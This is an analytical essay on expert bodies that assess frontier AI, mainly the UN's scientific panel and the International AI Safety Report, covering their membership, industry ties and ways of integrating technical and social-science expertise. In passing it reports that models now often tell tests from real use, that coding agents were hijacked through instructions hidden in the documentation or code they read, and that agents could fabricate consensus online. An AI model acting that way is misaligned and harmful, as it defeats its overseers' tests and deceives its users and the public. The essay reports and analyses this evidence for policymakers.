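# Assessing frontier AI and its effects on society in a single expert body

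## What an AI assessment body does, and why it needs two kinds of expertise

An assessment body is a group of experts appointed by governments or an international organisation to judge and summarise existing research for decision-makers. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Since 2023, governments have set up similar bodies for artificial intelligence, especially frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Two prominent examples are the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and the team behind the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report).

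Governments want an AI assessment body to tell them what frontier AI can do and how it affects economies, politics and people. Computer scientists mostly study the systems, while economists, lawyers and sociologists mostly study the effects. Whether one group of experts can report well on both is an open question.

### Assessment, research, testing and regulation

An assessment body evaluates existing research and collects no data of its own. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), for example, examines how young Americans in AI-exposed occupations were faring. Members of an assessment body read that paper alongside others, some of which reached different conclusions, and judge how far a minister can rely on the combined evidence when making a decision. They also identify what nobody knows yet. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists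 seven areas, including labour-market effects, where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions".

Testing concerns particular products. Before a release, a company or a government institute tests a model to see whether it is safe to ship. In 2025, according to the second Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Assessors, by contrast, look across many such tests and ask whether the method works. The report finds that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

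Regulators can require companies to report information, as EU law will for providers of high-risk AI systems when serious incidents occur, whereas the UN Panel cannot require anyone to report anything. The Panel's assessments must be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, which means they may inform choices and set out their consequences but may not recommend one. This distinction is less clear in practice, because a finding that safety tests are unreliable puts pressure on any government that relies on them, even without a recommendation.

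### The UN Panel and the Safety Report

The United Nations traces the UN Panel to the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted at the 2024 Summit of the Future. The General Assembly established the Panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Assembly asked for assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, so the Panel could not have confined itself to dangerous capabilities.

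The Panel must give the General Assembly one summary report a year and may also produce thematic briefs. Its 40 members, most of them AI specialists, serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They may form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the General Assembly and hear its views. The Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created as a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties. The Panel's mandate excludes military AI, and the Panel has interpreted that exclusion to cover the military side of chemical and biological misuse.

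The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, and they first met on 3 March in New York. On 1 July, less than four months later, they published the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It has seven domains:

- AI science and its likely trajectories
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
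- economic implications
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. It may strongly affect whether the Panel continues. The UN General Assembly can decide that when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

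The Safety Report is older and narrower. World leaders mandated it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and co-chair of the UN Panel, chairs its team of more than 30 writers, who have full discretion over the content. Nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations review the drafts, as do senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The second edition, published in February 2026, covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN Panel. They therefore dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered.

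### What each kind of expertise can answer

Technical expertise is knowledge of how to build, test and secure frontier AI systems, and how to make them fail. Technical experts can say which tasks a system completes and how often, whether a high test score reflects skill or memorised answers, and how an attacker might take over the system. Societal analysis uses the methods of the social sciences, law and the humanities to study AI's effects on work, markets, politics, rights, health and culture. Analysts can say who adopts a system, what happens to the people whose work it changes, and which laws or customs alter those effects.

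Suppose a labour minister asks whether AI agents, which can plan and use tools to act towards a goal, will displace junior programmers. The technical part of an answer might start with METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks agents can complete on their own, based on how long the tasks would take a human expert. The UN Panel reports that this length has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. But the Panel also reports that attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in the documentation or code the agents read. An employer who knows this may well keep a person in charge of the agent.

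None of this determines how many juniors the employer hires. A firm whose programmers finish sooner might cut staff, take on more projects, or have the same juniors check the agent's output. The choice depends on the demand for software, the cost of dismissing people, and whether anyone in the firm worries about where its senior programmers will come from in ten years.

The evidence on what employers have done so far is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among US workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found effects near zero on employment, hours and wages in Denmark. The UN Panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can produce different outcomes in different institutional environments. That is plausible, but two studies are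 not enough to establish it. The American figure is for the youngest workers, so part of the gap may come from whom the researchers counted. Neither result is specific to programmers. Company announcements are no better a guide, since the Panel warns of "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about AI, in the current wave of layoffs that firms blame on it. The Panel concludes that research does not yet give a clear view of the shape of labour-market effects.

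So the minister needs both kinds of knowledge together. Employment data describe the effects of systems that firms bought some time ago. If the data lag by two years and task length doubles every four to seven months, the newest agents handle tasks between 11 and 64 times as long as those the data cover. An economist has to know this before projecting the 15% forward, and an engineer has to know the evidence from Denmark before forecasting unemployment from the trend in task length.

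### Should one body do both?

The main argument for joining the two kinds of expertise is that AI's effects depend on both capabilities and institutions. In India, AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The UN Panel attributes the sight saved to the screening combined with an existing care network that made sure patients were treated afterwards. An assessor who looked only at how accurately the images were read would miss the care network's role.

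The Panel also cites a forecasting exercise in which economists, AI researchers and others estimated AI's contribution to US productivity. The vast majority of expert disagreement remained even when forecasters assumed the same progress in AI. This suggests that better forecasts of AI capabilities would not resolve the disagreement.

Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. If they receive an engineers' report on agents and an economists' report on jobs, each with its own assumptions about how fast agents improve, their officials have to reconcile the two themselves. This is hardest for the governments that most need outside help. A single baseline would also let negotiators spend their time deciding what to do instead of arguing about whose facts to use.

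Tony Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, thinks the UN Panel is well placed to assess both frontier AI and its effects on society. Oweke is a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, and earlier represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In his view, the Panel's spread of disciplines and regions enables reports that "uniquely combine frontier technological expertise with analysis of AI’s societal implications". He adds that industry funds much of AI research, which tilts it towards commercial applications at the expense of work on society. Oweke is judging the Panel's potential, and he points out that it has to invent its own working methods, whereas a plenary of member states sets the rules for the IPCC.

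A report that covers many subjects may not be authoritative on any of them. The Preliminary Report runs to about 40 pages before its references, on subjects from the loss of control over AI agents to smallholder farming. Its section on economic implications is less than two pages long, while the Safety Report has about five pages on the labour market alone. A labour economist will not learn much from two pages, and may wonder how carefully the Panel treated subjects they do not know.

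The worry seems justified for the Preliminary Report, but less clearly so for joint assessment in general. The Panel had under four months, so the deadline may explain the report's thinness just as well as its breadth does. Thematic briefs could add depth, although Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Splitting the work between two bodies is another option, but the Safety Report suggests that the subjects are hard to separate. Bengio and colleagues kept chapters on labour markets and human autonomy even after narrowing the report's scope to the frontier, and they list the economist Daron Acemoglu among their senior advisers.

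### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

How much breadth helps or hurts depends on what makes decision-makers use an assessment at all. A common answer comes from research on environmental policy. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), David Cash, William Clark and colleagues argued that efforts to bring science into policy are more likely to work when the information has credibility, salience and legitimacy together. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, had already defined the terms:

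- **Credibility:** whether a user thinks the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- **Salience:** whether it bears on a choice that the user faces, and arrives in time.
- **Legitimacy:** whether the user thinks the process was unbiased and fair, and took account of the values and concerns of different parties.

Audiences judge an assessment's salience, credibility and legitimacy for themselves, so the US Congress and farmers in Zimbabwe may judge the same document differently. Cash and colleagues also hold that an assessment must reach a threshold on each of the three, and that doing well on two does not make up for failing the third. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because its scientists had asked questions of little interest to them. In the early IPCC, participants from developing countries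 began to question the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world. For AI, timing is a particular threat to salience, because evidence may arrive too late to act on, a problem the UN Panel calls the evidence dilemma.

Oliver and Pearce, in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking*, still use the framework's three tests to explain whether evidence gets used, and other researchers have applied them in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*. The framework is more useful for classifying failures than for predicting them. Cash and colleagues worked from case studies of water, crops, fisheries and El Niño forecasts. They do not say where the thresholds lie, and they admit they have found no formula for balancing the three.

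Combining different kinds of knowledge can raise all three at once. Cash and colleagues observe that nobody can understand what a change in fisheries will do to local communities without both marine biology and economics. They also describe the assessments that preceded the collapse of cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador. These used catch data from the offshore fleet but had no parallel way to include the falling catches that inshore fishermen were seeing. This left the calculations incomplete, and the inshore fishermen thought the process was unfair. Similarly, an assessor who tests AI systems only in English will miss errors in other languages. The UN Panel cites a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

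Adding a subject to an assessment can also make it more salient but less credible. Ministers care about jobs, so a chapter on jobs makes an assessment more relevant to them. But most readers cannot check the science, and Cash and colleagues find that they judge credibility by who took part and by the organisation's track record. If economists call the jobs chapter weak, readers may trust the cybersecurity chapter less too. People who dislike an assessment's implications also tend to seize on its uncertainties, and societal analysis has many. For example, the forecasts of AI's economic effect that the UN Panel reviewed differ by about a factor of ten.

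Legitimacy can similarly conflict with salience. Including more countries and fields makes the process fairer, but it also broadens the range of topics. An official who wants to know how dangerous the newest cyber-capable models are has to look for the answer in a document that also covers crop forecasts and AI toys.

Technical expertise also creates a legitimacy problem, because so much knowledge of frontier AI sits inside a few companies. Oweke counts four of the UN Panel's 40 members with primary positions at big US technology firms, and doubts whether governments can keep the Panel free of the industry's influence. A large field of candidates doesn't guarantee that everyone accepts the outcome, either. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the 40 were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review, yet the Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent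 way" the Panel was chosen, as the Inquirer reported. Better evidence on AI would not answer that objection, because it is about procedure.

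## Choosing members from different disciplines

When the General Assembly set up the UN Panel, it put exact limits on members' nationality but asked only in general terms for "an interdisciplinary perspective". The Panel has members from 37 countries. About four in five members are computer scientists or AI researchers, and at most one member is an economist.

### From open call to appointment

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people. He had to look for outstanding expertise in "artificial intelligence and related fields" and for geographical and gender balance. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Governments could nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General had to give their nominations "due consideration". Oweke recounts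 that developing countries wanted governments to be more involved in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Applicants filled in an online form and emailed a CV of up to three pages, in English, for an unpaid post. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* divides the expertise it seeks into three groups:

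- AI itself, including machine learning methods, safety and security
- applied AI, in areas such as health, climate, agriculture and online misinformation
- related fields, such as ethics, rights, governance and AI's impacts on society and the economy

In the call, the words "social sciences" appear only under applied AI, in a list of areas where people use the technology. A labour economist who studies automation could have applied under "related fields", but might not have realised that the UN wanted labour economists.

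The UN received over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. That is about 65 for each seat. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. All three belong to the UN system, and the digital office also coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The review was therefore not independent of the UN, although Guterres called it independent.

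According to the FAQ, each candidate's expertise was assessed, and 40 were then chosen with geography, gender and an interdisciplinary perspective also taken into account. The FAQ does not explain how reviewers weighed these criteria against each other, or how many applicants came from each discipline. A shortage of social scientists on the Panel could therefore mean that few applied or that reviewers preferred other candidates, and these two problems would need different remedies.

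Guterres proposed 40 members in early February 2026, and the Assembly appointed them on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had asked for a recorded vote, voted against, as did Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated, because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records this objection and Mexico's praise for the "solid balance" of disciplines. The delegates voted on the list as a whole, so they could not reject one member or ask for another economist.

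### Who the 40 members are

The United Nations' *Panel Members* has a short biography of each member. The tables below are based on those biographies, with each person counted once.

People with a profession or training outside AI count under that discipline, so a physician who now runs AI projects counts under medicine. Everyone else counts under the field of their post or research, or the first field listed if they hold joint posts. Classification by employer uses each person's first current post or organisation.

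| Main discipline | Members | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, AI and related engineering | 32 | Yoshua Bengio and 31 others |
| Physics | 2 | Melahat Bilge Demirköz, Román Orús |
| Economics | 1 | Leslie Teo |
| Philosophy | 1 | Mark Coeckelbergh |
| Medicine | 1 | Bilal Mateen |
| Journalism | 1 | Maria Ressa |
| Children's rights in digital settings | 1 | Sonia Livingstone |
| AI governance | 1 | Andrei Neznamov |

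| Main employer | Members | Who |
|---|---|---|
| University | 26 | Yoshua Bengio and 25 others |
| Large US technology company | 4 | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) |
| Other company | 2 | Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing) |
| Research institute or national programme | 4 | Qinghua Lu, Andrei Neznamov, Leslie Teo, Jian Wang |
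| Non-profit organisation | 1 | Bilal Mateen (PATH) |
| News organisation | 1 | Maria Ressa (Rappler) |
| None given | 2 | Carlos Coello Coello, Haitao Song |

The figure of 32 depends slightly on how members are classified. Teo and Mateen both run AI work today, so counting them by their current jobs would raise it to 34. Martha Palmer works in both computer science and linguistics, and Dramé's company has an environmental focus, so another reader might count only 30. No reasonable classification would make the Panel's split close to even.

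Kherroubi Garcia (2026), who founded a network on responsible AI, reached a similar result in *Tech Futures* soon after the appointments. He found a "clear bias towards computer science and engineering", and counted two physicists and one member each from philosophy, environmental sciences, psychology, English, law and medicine. If his list is complete, it also leaves 32 people in computing and engineering, although some of his categories differ from those in the table. No biography mentions a background in English, which suggests that he relied partly on members' degrees.

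Teo is the only member who might be called an economist. He leads the development of a large language model at AI Singapore and was previously chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. His biography doesn't list a degree, so it doesn't make clear whether he trained as an economist. No biography describes a political scientist, although Ressa, a journalist, is a professor at Columbia University's school of international and public affairs, and Aleksandra Korolova, a computer scientist, has a joint post in public affairs at Princeton. Sociology, anthropology and history are not represented.

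The UN describes the same people as multidisciplinary, which is reasonable under its own three categories of background: core technical AI; applied AI, with safety and infrastructure; and AI policy, ethics and impact. A computer scientist who studies unfair algorithms could fall into the third category. Korolova studies AI's effects on society, and Hoda Heidari's post at Carnegie Mellon is partly in "societal computing". Several others specialise in how people use computers. Such members may be the best at explaining technical results to lawyers and legal problems to engineers.

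Computer scientists are less likely to know how to judge a dispute in labour economics. Suppose employment falls among young programmers after a new AI model comes out. To say how much of the fall AI caused, someone has to consider interest rates, earlier over-hiring and which workers make a fair comparison group. Economists spend years learning to do this and still disagree. A panel of 32 economists and one computer scientist would have similar difficulty judging a dispute over whether a model had recognised a safety test.

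Kherroubi Garcia also found that more than half of the members work in Europe or North America. Nine work in the United States, though only two members are US nationals. Eight members are nationals of African countries, but only three members work in Africa. Adji Bousso Dieng, for instance, is Senegalese and teaches at Princeton, while Rita Orji is Nigerian and teaches at Dalhousie University in Canada.

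Kherroubi Garcia points out that people who move abroad keep their identities, and that living in two countries adds to what they know. But a Panel that reports on AI adoption also needs members who see how hospitals, schools and employers in poorer countries use AI now. For that purpose, it may be more useful to count members by where they work.

### Why each field gets one seat or none

Even if the UN wanted more social scientists on the Panel, it would soon run out of seats. Economics, political science, sociology, law, psychology, anthropology, education, public health, history and philosophy all have an obvious bearing on AI's effects. Appointing one person from each of these ten fields for each of the UN's five regions would require 50 seats, not counting any for computer scientists.

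In practice, the constraints are even tighter. Grouped by nationality into the UN's regional groups, the Panel has 15 members from Western Europe and allied countries, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The three Eastern Europeans are a computer scientist from Latvia, another from Poland, and Neznamov. Adding an Eastern European economist would mean dropping one of them or taking a seat from another region. The Panel also has 19 women and 21 men, so replacing one member may mean replacing another to keep the gender balance.

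Giving each field one seat can also leave parts of that field uncovered. Economists, for example, specialise in labour, growth, competition, trade or finance, and a specialist in one may know little about the others. The Preliminary Report's domain on human rights, information and democracy alone has enough work for a lawyer, a political scientist and a media researcher.

These limits explain why no social science has three or four members, but not why computing has 32, because the nationality and gender rules apply equally to every discipline. The UN could have replaced a computer scientist with an economist of the same nationality and gender, and with 2,600 applications, it seems unlikely that all 37 countries lacked suitable economists. The wording of the criteria probably contributed more to computing's share. Candidates needed outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and a professor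 of machine learning meets that test more obviously than a professor of labour law who has written a few papers on algorithms.

There is a good argument for a technical majority, though. The Panel has to keep up with a field whose systems change several times a year. Few governments can assess frontier models themselves, while most already employ economists and lawyers. If members could be strong in only one area, it should arguably be the one governments lack. But this argument would justify a majority of perhaps 25, which leaves 15 seats for everyone else. It also assumes that the 32 are experts on frontier AI, and many aren't. Some work on optimisation algorithms, data visualisation or satellite and health data, which doesn't qualify them to judge whether a company can keep control of its newest agents.

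### Members who work for AI companies

Oweke does not name the four members with primary posts at large US technology firms, but the four in the table are the only ones whose biographies fit. Their presence on the panel raises a problem that any AI assessment body will face. Companies train the most capable models, see how customers use them and run tests that they may never publish. Outsiders often have to study a model after its release, with whatever access the company grants. A panel without anyone from industry could easily be a year behind on some questions.

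Those same people have a stake in the answers. A finding that AI agents are unreliable could cost the companies that sell them a great deal of money. Oweke adds that some of the four companies have faced accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. Even an honest member may hesitate to endorse a sentence that will annoy their employer.

The UN tries to manage this mainly through declarations of interest and a limit of two members per affiliation. The limit stops Google from taking five seats, but it doesn't stop several companies with similar interests from taking them. Counting members by main employer also misses some ties to companies. Neznamov, listed in the table under a research institute, is also a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank. Tuka Alhanai is a researcher at New York University Abu Dhabi and a founding partner of an AI services firm, and Piotr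 Sankowski co-founded a company. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business before he moved to a research laboratory.

The Panel may not be getting much inside knowledge in return. Nickel's biography is the only one that mentions frontier AI. Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that works on social problems, and Barral's work at Google DeepMind covers healthcare as well as AI research. No Panel member lists OpenAI or Anthropic, two leading developers, as an employer. Confidentiality agreements probably also stop industry members from sharing the unpublished results that would make them most useful.

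The European Commission set a stricter rule when it sought 60 experts for its own scientific panel on AI, requiring them to remain independent of any AI provider. That panel alerts the EU's AI Office to emerging risks, so a member employed by a provider could have to report on their own company or a competitor. The case for excluding company employees is weaker when a panel only summarises research.

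The Safety Report uses a third arrangement. None of its writers lists a developer of frontier models as an employer, but Bengio and colleagues sent drafts to companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies could point out errors, and the writers decided what to change. This seems better than giving companies seats, since it involves more of the leading developers and keeps their employees out of the final decisions. Industry still has some influence, because companies also fund a lot of university research.

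### How other bodies find social scientists

The *International AI Safety Report* also puts governments' nominees on a separate advisory panel, so its writing team doesn't have to include someone from every region. The panel members listed in July 2025 were largely officials, science advisers and computer scientists. Two held legal posts, and none was listed as an economist. If countries had chosen the writers, the team might have looked much like the UN Panel.

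The report includes social scientists as advisers and reviewers. Its 24 senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the political scientist Helen Margetts and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. The economists David Autor and Anton Korinek reviewed material informally. However, most of the senior advisers are computer scientists, and advisers only comment on what others have written. The report lists its writers by affiliation, not discipline, so a count like the one above isn't possible.

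Four people link the Safety Report to the UN Panel: Bengio, Teresa Ludermir, Bernhard Schölkopf and Balaraman Ravindran. All four are computer scientists, so the two bodies share some technical expertise. But the UN Panel has no direct link to the Safety Report's best-known social scientists.

A narrower subject makes the choice of members much easier. The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, have twice asked the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell to co-chair a committee on technology and the workforce. A committee that studies only one country's workforce can recruit several labour economists and still have room for engineers, and it doesn't need a philosopher, a physician or a member from each region. The UN panel could also have a social scientist and a computer scientist as co-chairs without narrowing its subject. Its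 current co-chairs are a computer scientist and a journalist.

Adding seats would not necessarily balance the disciplines. Social scientists have long complained that they are too few on the IPCC and on IPBES, its equivalent for biodiversity, even though both bodies use hundreds of authors. Natural scientists founded both fields of assessment and framed many of the early questions, which affects whom governments think to nominate. Something similar may be happening with AI, since people who hear "AI expert" usually picture someone who builds AI.

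### Members, outside contributors and staff

The current members' terms run until 11 February 2029. Unless some leave early, the Panel will have roughly the same mix of disciplines for at least its next two annual reports. Any improvement before then has to come from people who are not members.

The resolution lets the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consult outsiders, but the Panel had little time to do so before its first report. In the three months it spent preparing the Preliminary Report, it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Unpaid members with full-time jobs could hardly have organised a large consultation as well. The Panel describes the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts".

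Staff helped to fill the gap. Three people from the United Nations University supported the drafting and editing, and answered to the Panel on content. Nine rapporteurs came from other UN bodies: three from UNESCO, two each from the ITU and the UN human rights office, and one each from the UN Industrial Development Organization and the Department of Peace Operations. None came from the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, even though jobs are among the Panel's weakest subjects. Adding a rapporteur from that agency would cost little and would not require a General Assembly vote.

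Outside contributors can offer more depth than members. If the Panel wants to know why studies of young workers disagree, it can ask five labour economists this year and five education researchers the next, choosing them for the question at hand regardless of nationality. The economists might also write a better chapter than a single economist member who feels obliged to cover the entire economy.

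But someone on the Panel has to choose the contributors and judge what they send in. A computer scientist who asks two economists about wages and gets opposite answers may print both, or trust the more confident one. Contributors who only advise informally have no say if members later cut or soften a finding. Readers who can't check a chapter's methods often judge it by who took part, as Cash and colleagues observed, so a list of consulted experts at the back may reassure them less than a known economist among the members.

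The Panel therefore needs some social scientists as members, though it doesn't need one from every field. Two economists and perhaps three people from political science, sociology and law could commission work from outsiders and spot a weak study. That would still leave around 27 seats for computer scientists. Until the next appointments, the Panel could get some of this benefit by naming outside economists as authors of the economic chapter and publishing their reasons when they disagree with the members. The simplest change for 2029 would be to ask specifically for economists, political scientists and sociologists in the open call, and to report how many of each applied.

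## One panel, separate working groups or two bodies

Someone has to decide who writes each part of an assessment and how its findings reach the people writing the other parts. An economist writing about jobs, for example, needs a timely account of what AI agents can do, in terms an economist can use. A body can divide one report by subject, set up separate working groups, or employ a permanent staff with outside advisers. Governments can also split the work between two bodies.

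### A single panel that writes by domain

The UN Panel wrote one report together. Chapter 3 of the Preliminary Report covers the seven domains one by one, giving each a "main takeaway", a list of key points and often a boxed case. Chapter 2 sets out eight findings that cut across the domains, such as the uneven coverage of the world's languages. In principle, domain authors contribute their results to chapter 2 and the executive summary, and learn from chapter 2 what the others have found.

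One way to test this is to follow a single technical finding through the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. In chapter 2, the Panel calls AI agents a "step change". They can run code, operate whole computers and manage other agents. On one set of AI research tasks, they outperform human researchers when the work takes up to two hours but succeed less often on eight-hour tasks. The Panel warns that current oversight can't adequately manage the risk of losing control of them. The executive summary adds that agents raise "urgent questions for labour markets".

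The chapter on economic implications describes a scenario in which wages fall sharply once machines do about 80% of tasks, but it doesn't mention agents or discuss whether they bring that scenario closer. The chapter on AI science calls agents "a new digital workforce" and predicts that AI will become an "economic actor" in the long term. The boldest economic claims about agents are therefore in the science chapter, which gives no economic evidence for them.

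The rights chapter doesn't mention agents either. According to chapter 2, agents could run influence operations without a break, infiltrate online communities and fabricate a consensus. The rights chapter also covers fabricated consensus and cites the same two works, but treats it as a problem of AI-generated content in general. The difference matters to a legislator because a rule that makes companies label AI-generated text does little about a thousand agents that hold accounts and talk to each other.

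The finding does appear in the governance chapter, where the Panel concludes that testers should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, and that testing one agent can't reveal the risks of several interacting. But the Panel doesn't mention liability in that chapter, although it says in Chapter 2 that liability rules need to account for who controls an agent and asks in the economic chapter how liability law will adapt to AI.

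The executive summary also changed some details. Chapters 2 and 3 report that automated laboratories produced over ten times as much data in materials research. The summary turns this into a tenfold increase in "the speed of materials discovery", which is a much stronger claim, because a laboratory can produce ten times the data without finding ten times as many useful materials. The economic chapter reports that roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, but the summary gives the baseline as 1945 and leaves out the country.

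The short deadline probably explains many of these slips. But they show that chapters in the same report can rest on different assumptions. The report lists the Panel's 40 members but not who wrote which chapter, so readers can't tell whether anyone was responsible for tracking how agents are treated across chapters. The Panel could give that job to one member for each cross-cutting finding. That member would ask whoever wrote on each of the seven domains whether the finding changes their conclusions, and get the answers in writing.

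### How the IPCC's working groups share scenarios

The IPCC divides its authors into three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how people can adapt, and Working Group III how to cut emissions. Each publishes its own long report, and a synthesis report then combines the findings. The whole process takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024).

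The groups could easily contradict each other. If Working Group II assumed a small and rich world population while Working Group III assumed a large and poor one, the flood damage in one report and the cost of clean energy in the other would be estimated for different futures. Shared scenarios are meant to prevent this.

The main scenarios in the IPCC's most recent full assessment each combine a socio-economic pathway with an emissions pathway. The socio-economic pathway describes population, income, education, technology and cooperation between countries. The emissions pathway describes what people put into the atmosphere, and its label gives the resulting extra heating in 2100. SSP2-4.5, for example, combines the second of five socio-economic pathways with an emissions pathway that leads to about 4.5 watts of extra heating per square metre.

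Researchers outside the IPCC do most of the work with these scenarios:

1. Energy and economic modellers turn a socio-economic pathway into emissions for each year.
2. Climate modellers use those emissions to calculate temperature, rainfall and sea level.
3. Impact researchers combine the climate results with the pathway's population and incomes, and estimate crop losses or flood damage.
4. The working groups assess the published papers.

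Working groups also pass results directly to each other. In the latest assessment, Working Group III used simple climate models to sort more than a thousand emissions scenarios by how much warming they would cause. Researchers had tuned these models to match Working Group I's conclusions, so the people writing about energy policy and those writing about physics used the same relationship between emissions and temperature.

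The main weakness is the delay between steps. Impact researchers can't begin until climate modellers have finished, and then they need time to publish. Working Group I's 2021 report drew on a new generation of climate models. Working Group II reported about six months later, but much of the research it assessed still relied on the previous generation. Scenarios can also stay in use after their assumptions are out of date. Many studies used the highest emissions pathway to show where the world was heading, even after cheaper renewable energy had made it less likely.

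If AI assessors had to wait that long for each other's work, developers would replace the agents in question before anyone had published on their effects. Climate researchers reduced this kind of delay by fixing a few levels of future heating in advance, so that climate modellers and socio-economic modellers could work at the same time. AI assessors could similarly agree on a few levels of capability, and economists and lawyers could study each level before any system reached it.

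### What a shared AI scenario would have to specify

AI has no common unit like watts per square metre. The nearest equivalent is the length of task that an agent can complete, but METR measures it mainly on software tasks, and its growth rate is uncertain. Suppose a labour chapter uses a doubling time of seven months and a security chapter uses four, both within the range that the UN Panel reports. In three years, agents would be able to complete tasks about 35 times as long as today's according to the labour chapter and 512 times as long according to the security chapter, so a minister who read both would have conflicting forecasts to plan from.

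The 2026 Safety Report already provides a starting point. In it, Bengio and colleagues used work by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute to describe more specific scenarios. They consider it plausible that by 2030 AI progress will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research.

These scenarios describe what AI can do, which isn't enough to predict its effects. In the forecasting exercise that the UN Panel cites, the median US productivity forecast for 2030 was about 1.2% a year, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI progressed rapidly, but agreeing on AI progress did little to bring the forecasters together. So an AI scenario needs a social half, like the climate ones:

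| Part of the scenario | What it would have to fix | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Length and type of task at a stated success rate, including office and physical work | Everyone |
| Reliability and security | How often agents fail or attackers hijack them, and how much human checking they need | Economists, lawyers |
| Cost and access | Price per task, which countries can buy the system, and whether anyone can download it | Security and development experts |
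| Adoption | How quickly firms and public services put it to use, by region | Economists, health and education experts |
| Institutions | Employment law, taxes, schooling and AI regulation | Economists, political scientists |
| Feedback | How far AI speeds up AI research, and how far its revenue pays for more computing power | AI researchers, economists |

Feedback is harder to handle here than in the climate scenarios. If firms adopt agents quickly, developers earn more and can train larger models, so the economists' results change the engineers' starting point. The two groups would have to exchange results at least once before finalizing the numbers.

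Combining these variables in every possible way would give hundreds of scenarios, too many for anyone to use, but four might be enough. One could combine fast progress with slow adoption, so that attackers have very capable agents while most hospitals and employers still use old ones. In that scenario, security experts would have a lot to write about and labour economists fairly little, but each group would know what the other had assumed.

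The scenarios would need a date and a version number. They would also need authors whom governments can't overrule, because choosing a scenario can look like taking sides. Pouget and colleagues expect political interference to be easiest where scientists are least certain, for instance when they assign likelihoods to possible futures.

### Permanent staff with outside advisers

The US Congress had a different arrangement from 1972 to 1995, when the permanent staff of its Office of Technology Assessment included engineers and natural scientists alongside economists, lawyers and other social scientists. Congressional committees asked for studies, and a board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, decided which to approve. For each study the staff recruited an advisory panel, which might include academics, campaigners and people from companies and trade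 unions. The panel commented on plans and drafts, but the staff wrote the report and were responsible for its content.

With this arrangement, engineers and economists share findings within the project team. If they disagree about what a machine can do, they can settle it in person months before any chapter is published. In 1984, for example, the office published a study of factory automation that covered robots and design software together with employment, training and working conditions. Few part-time panels could integrate these subjects as closely.

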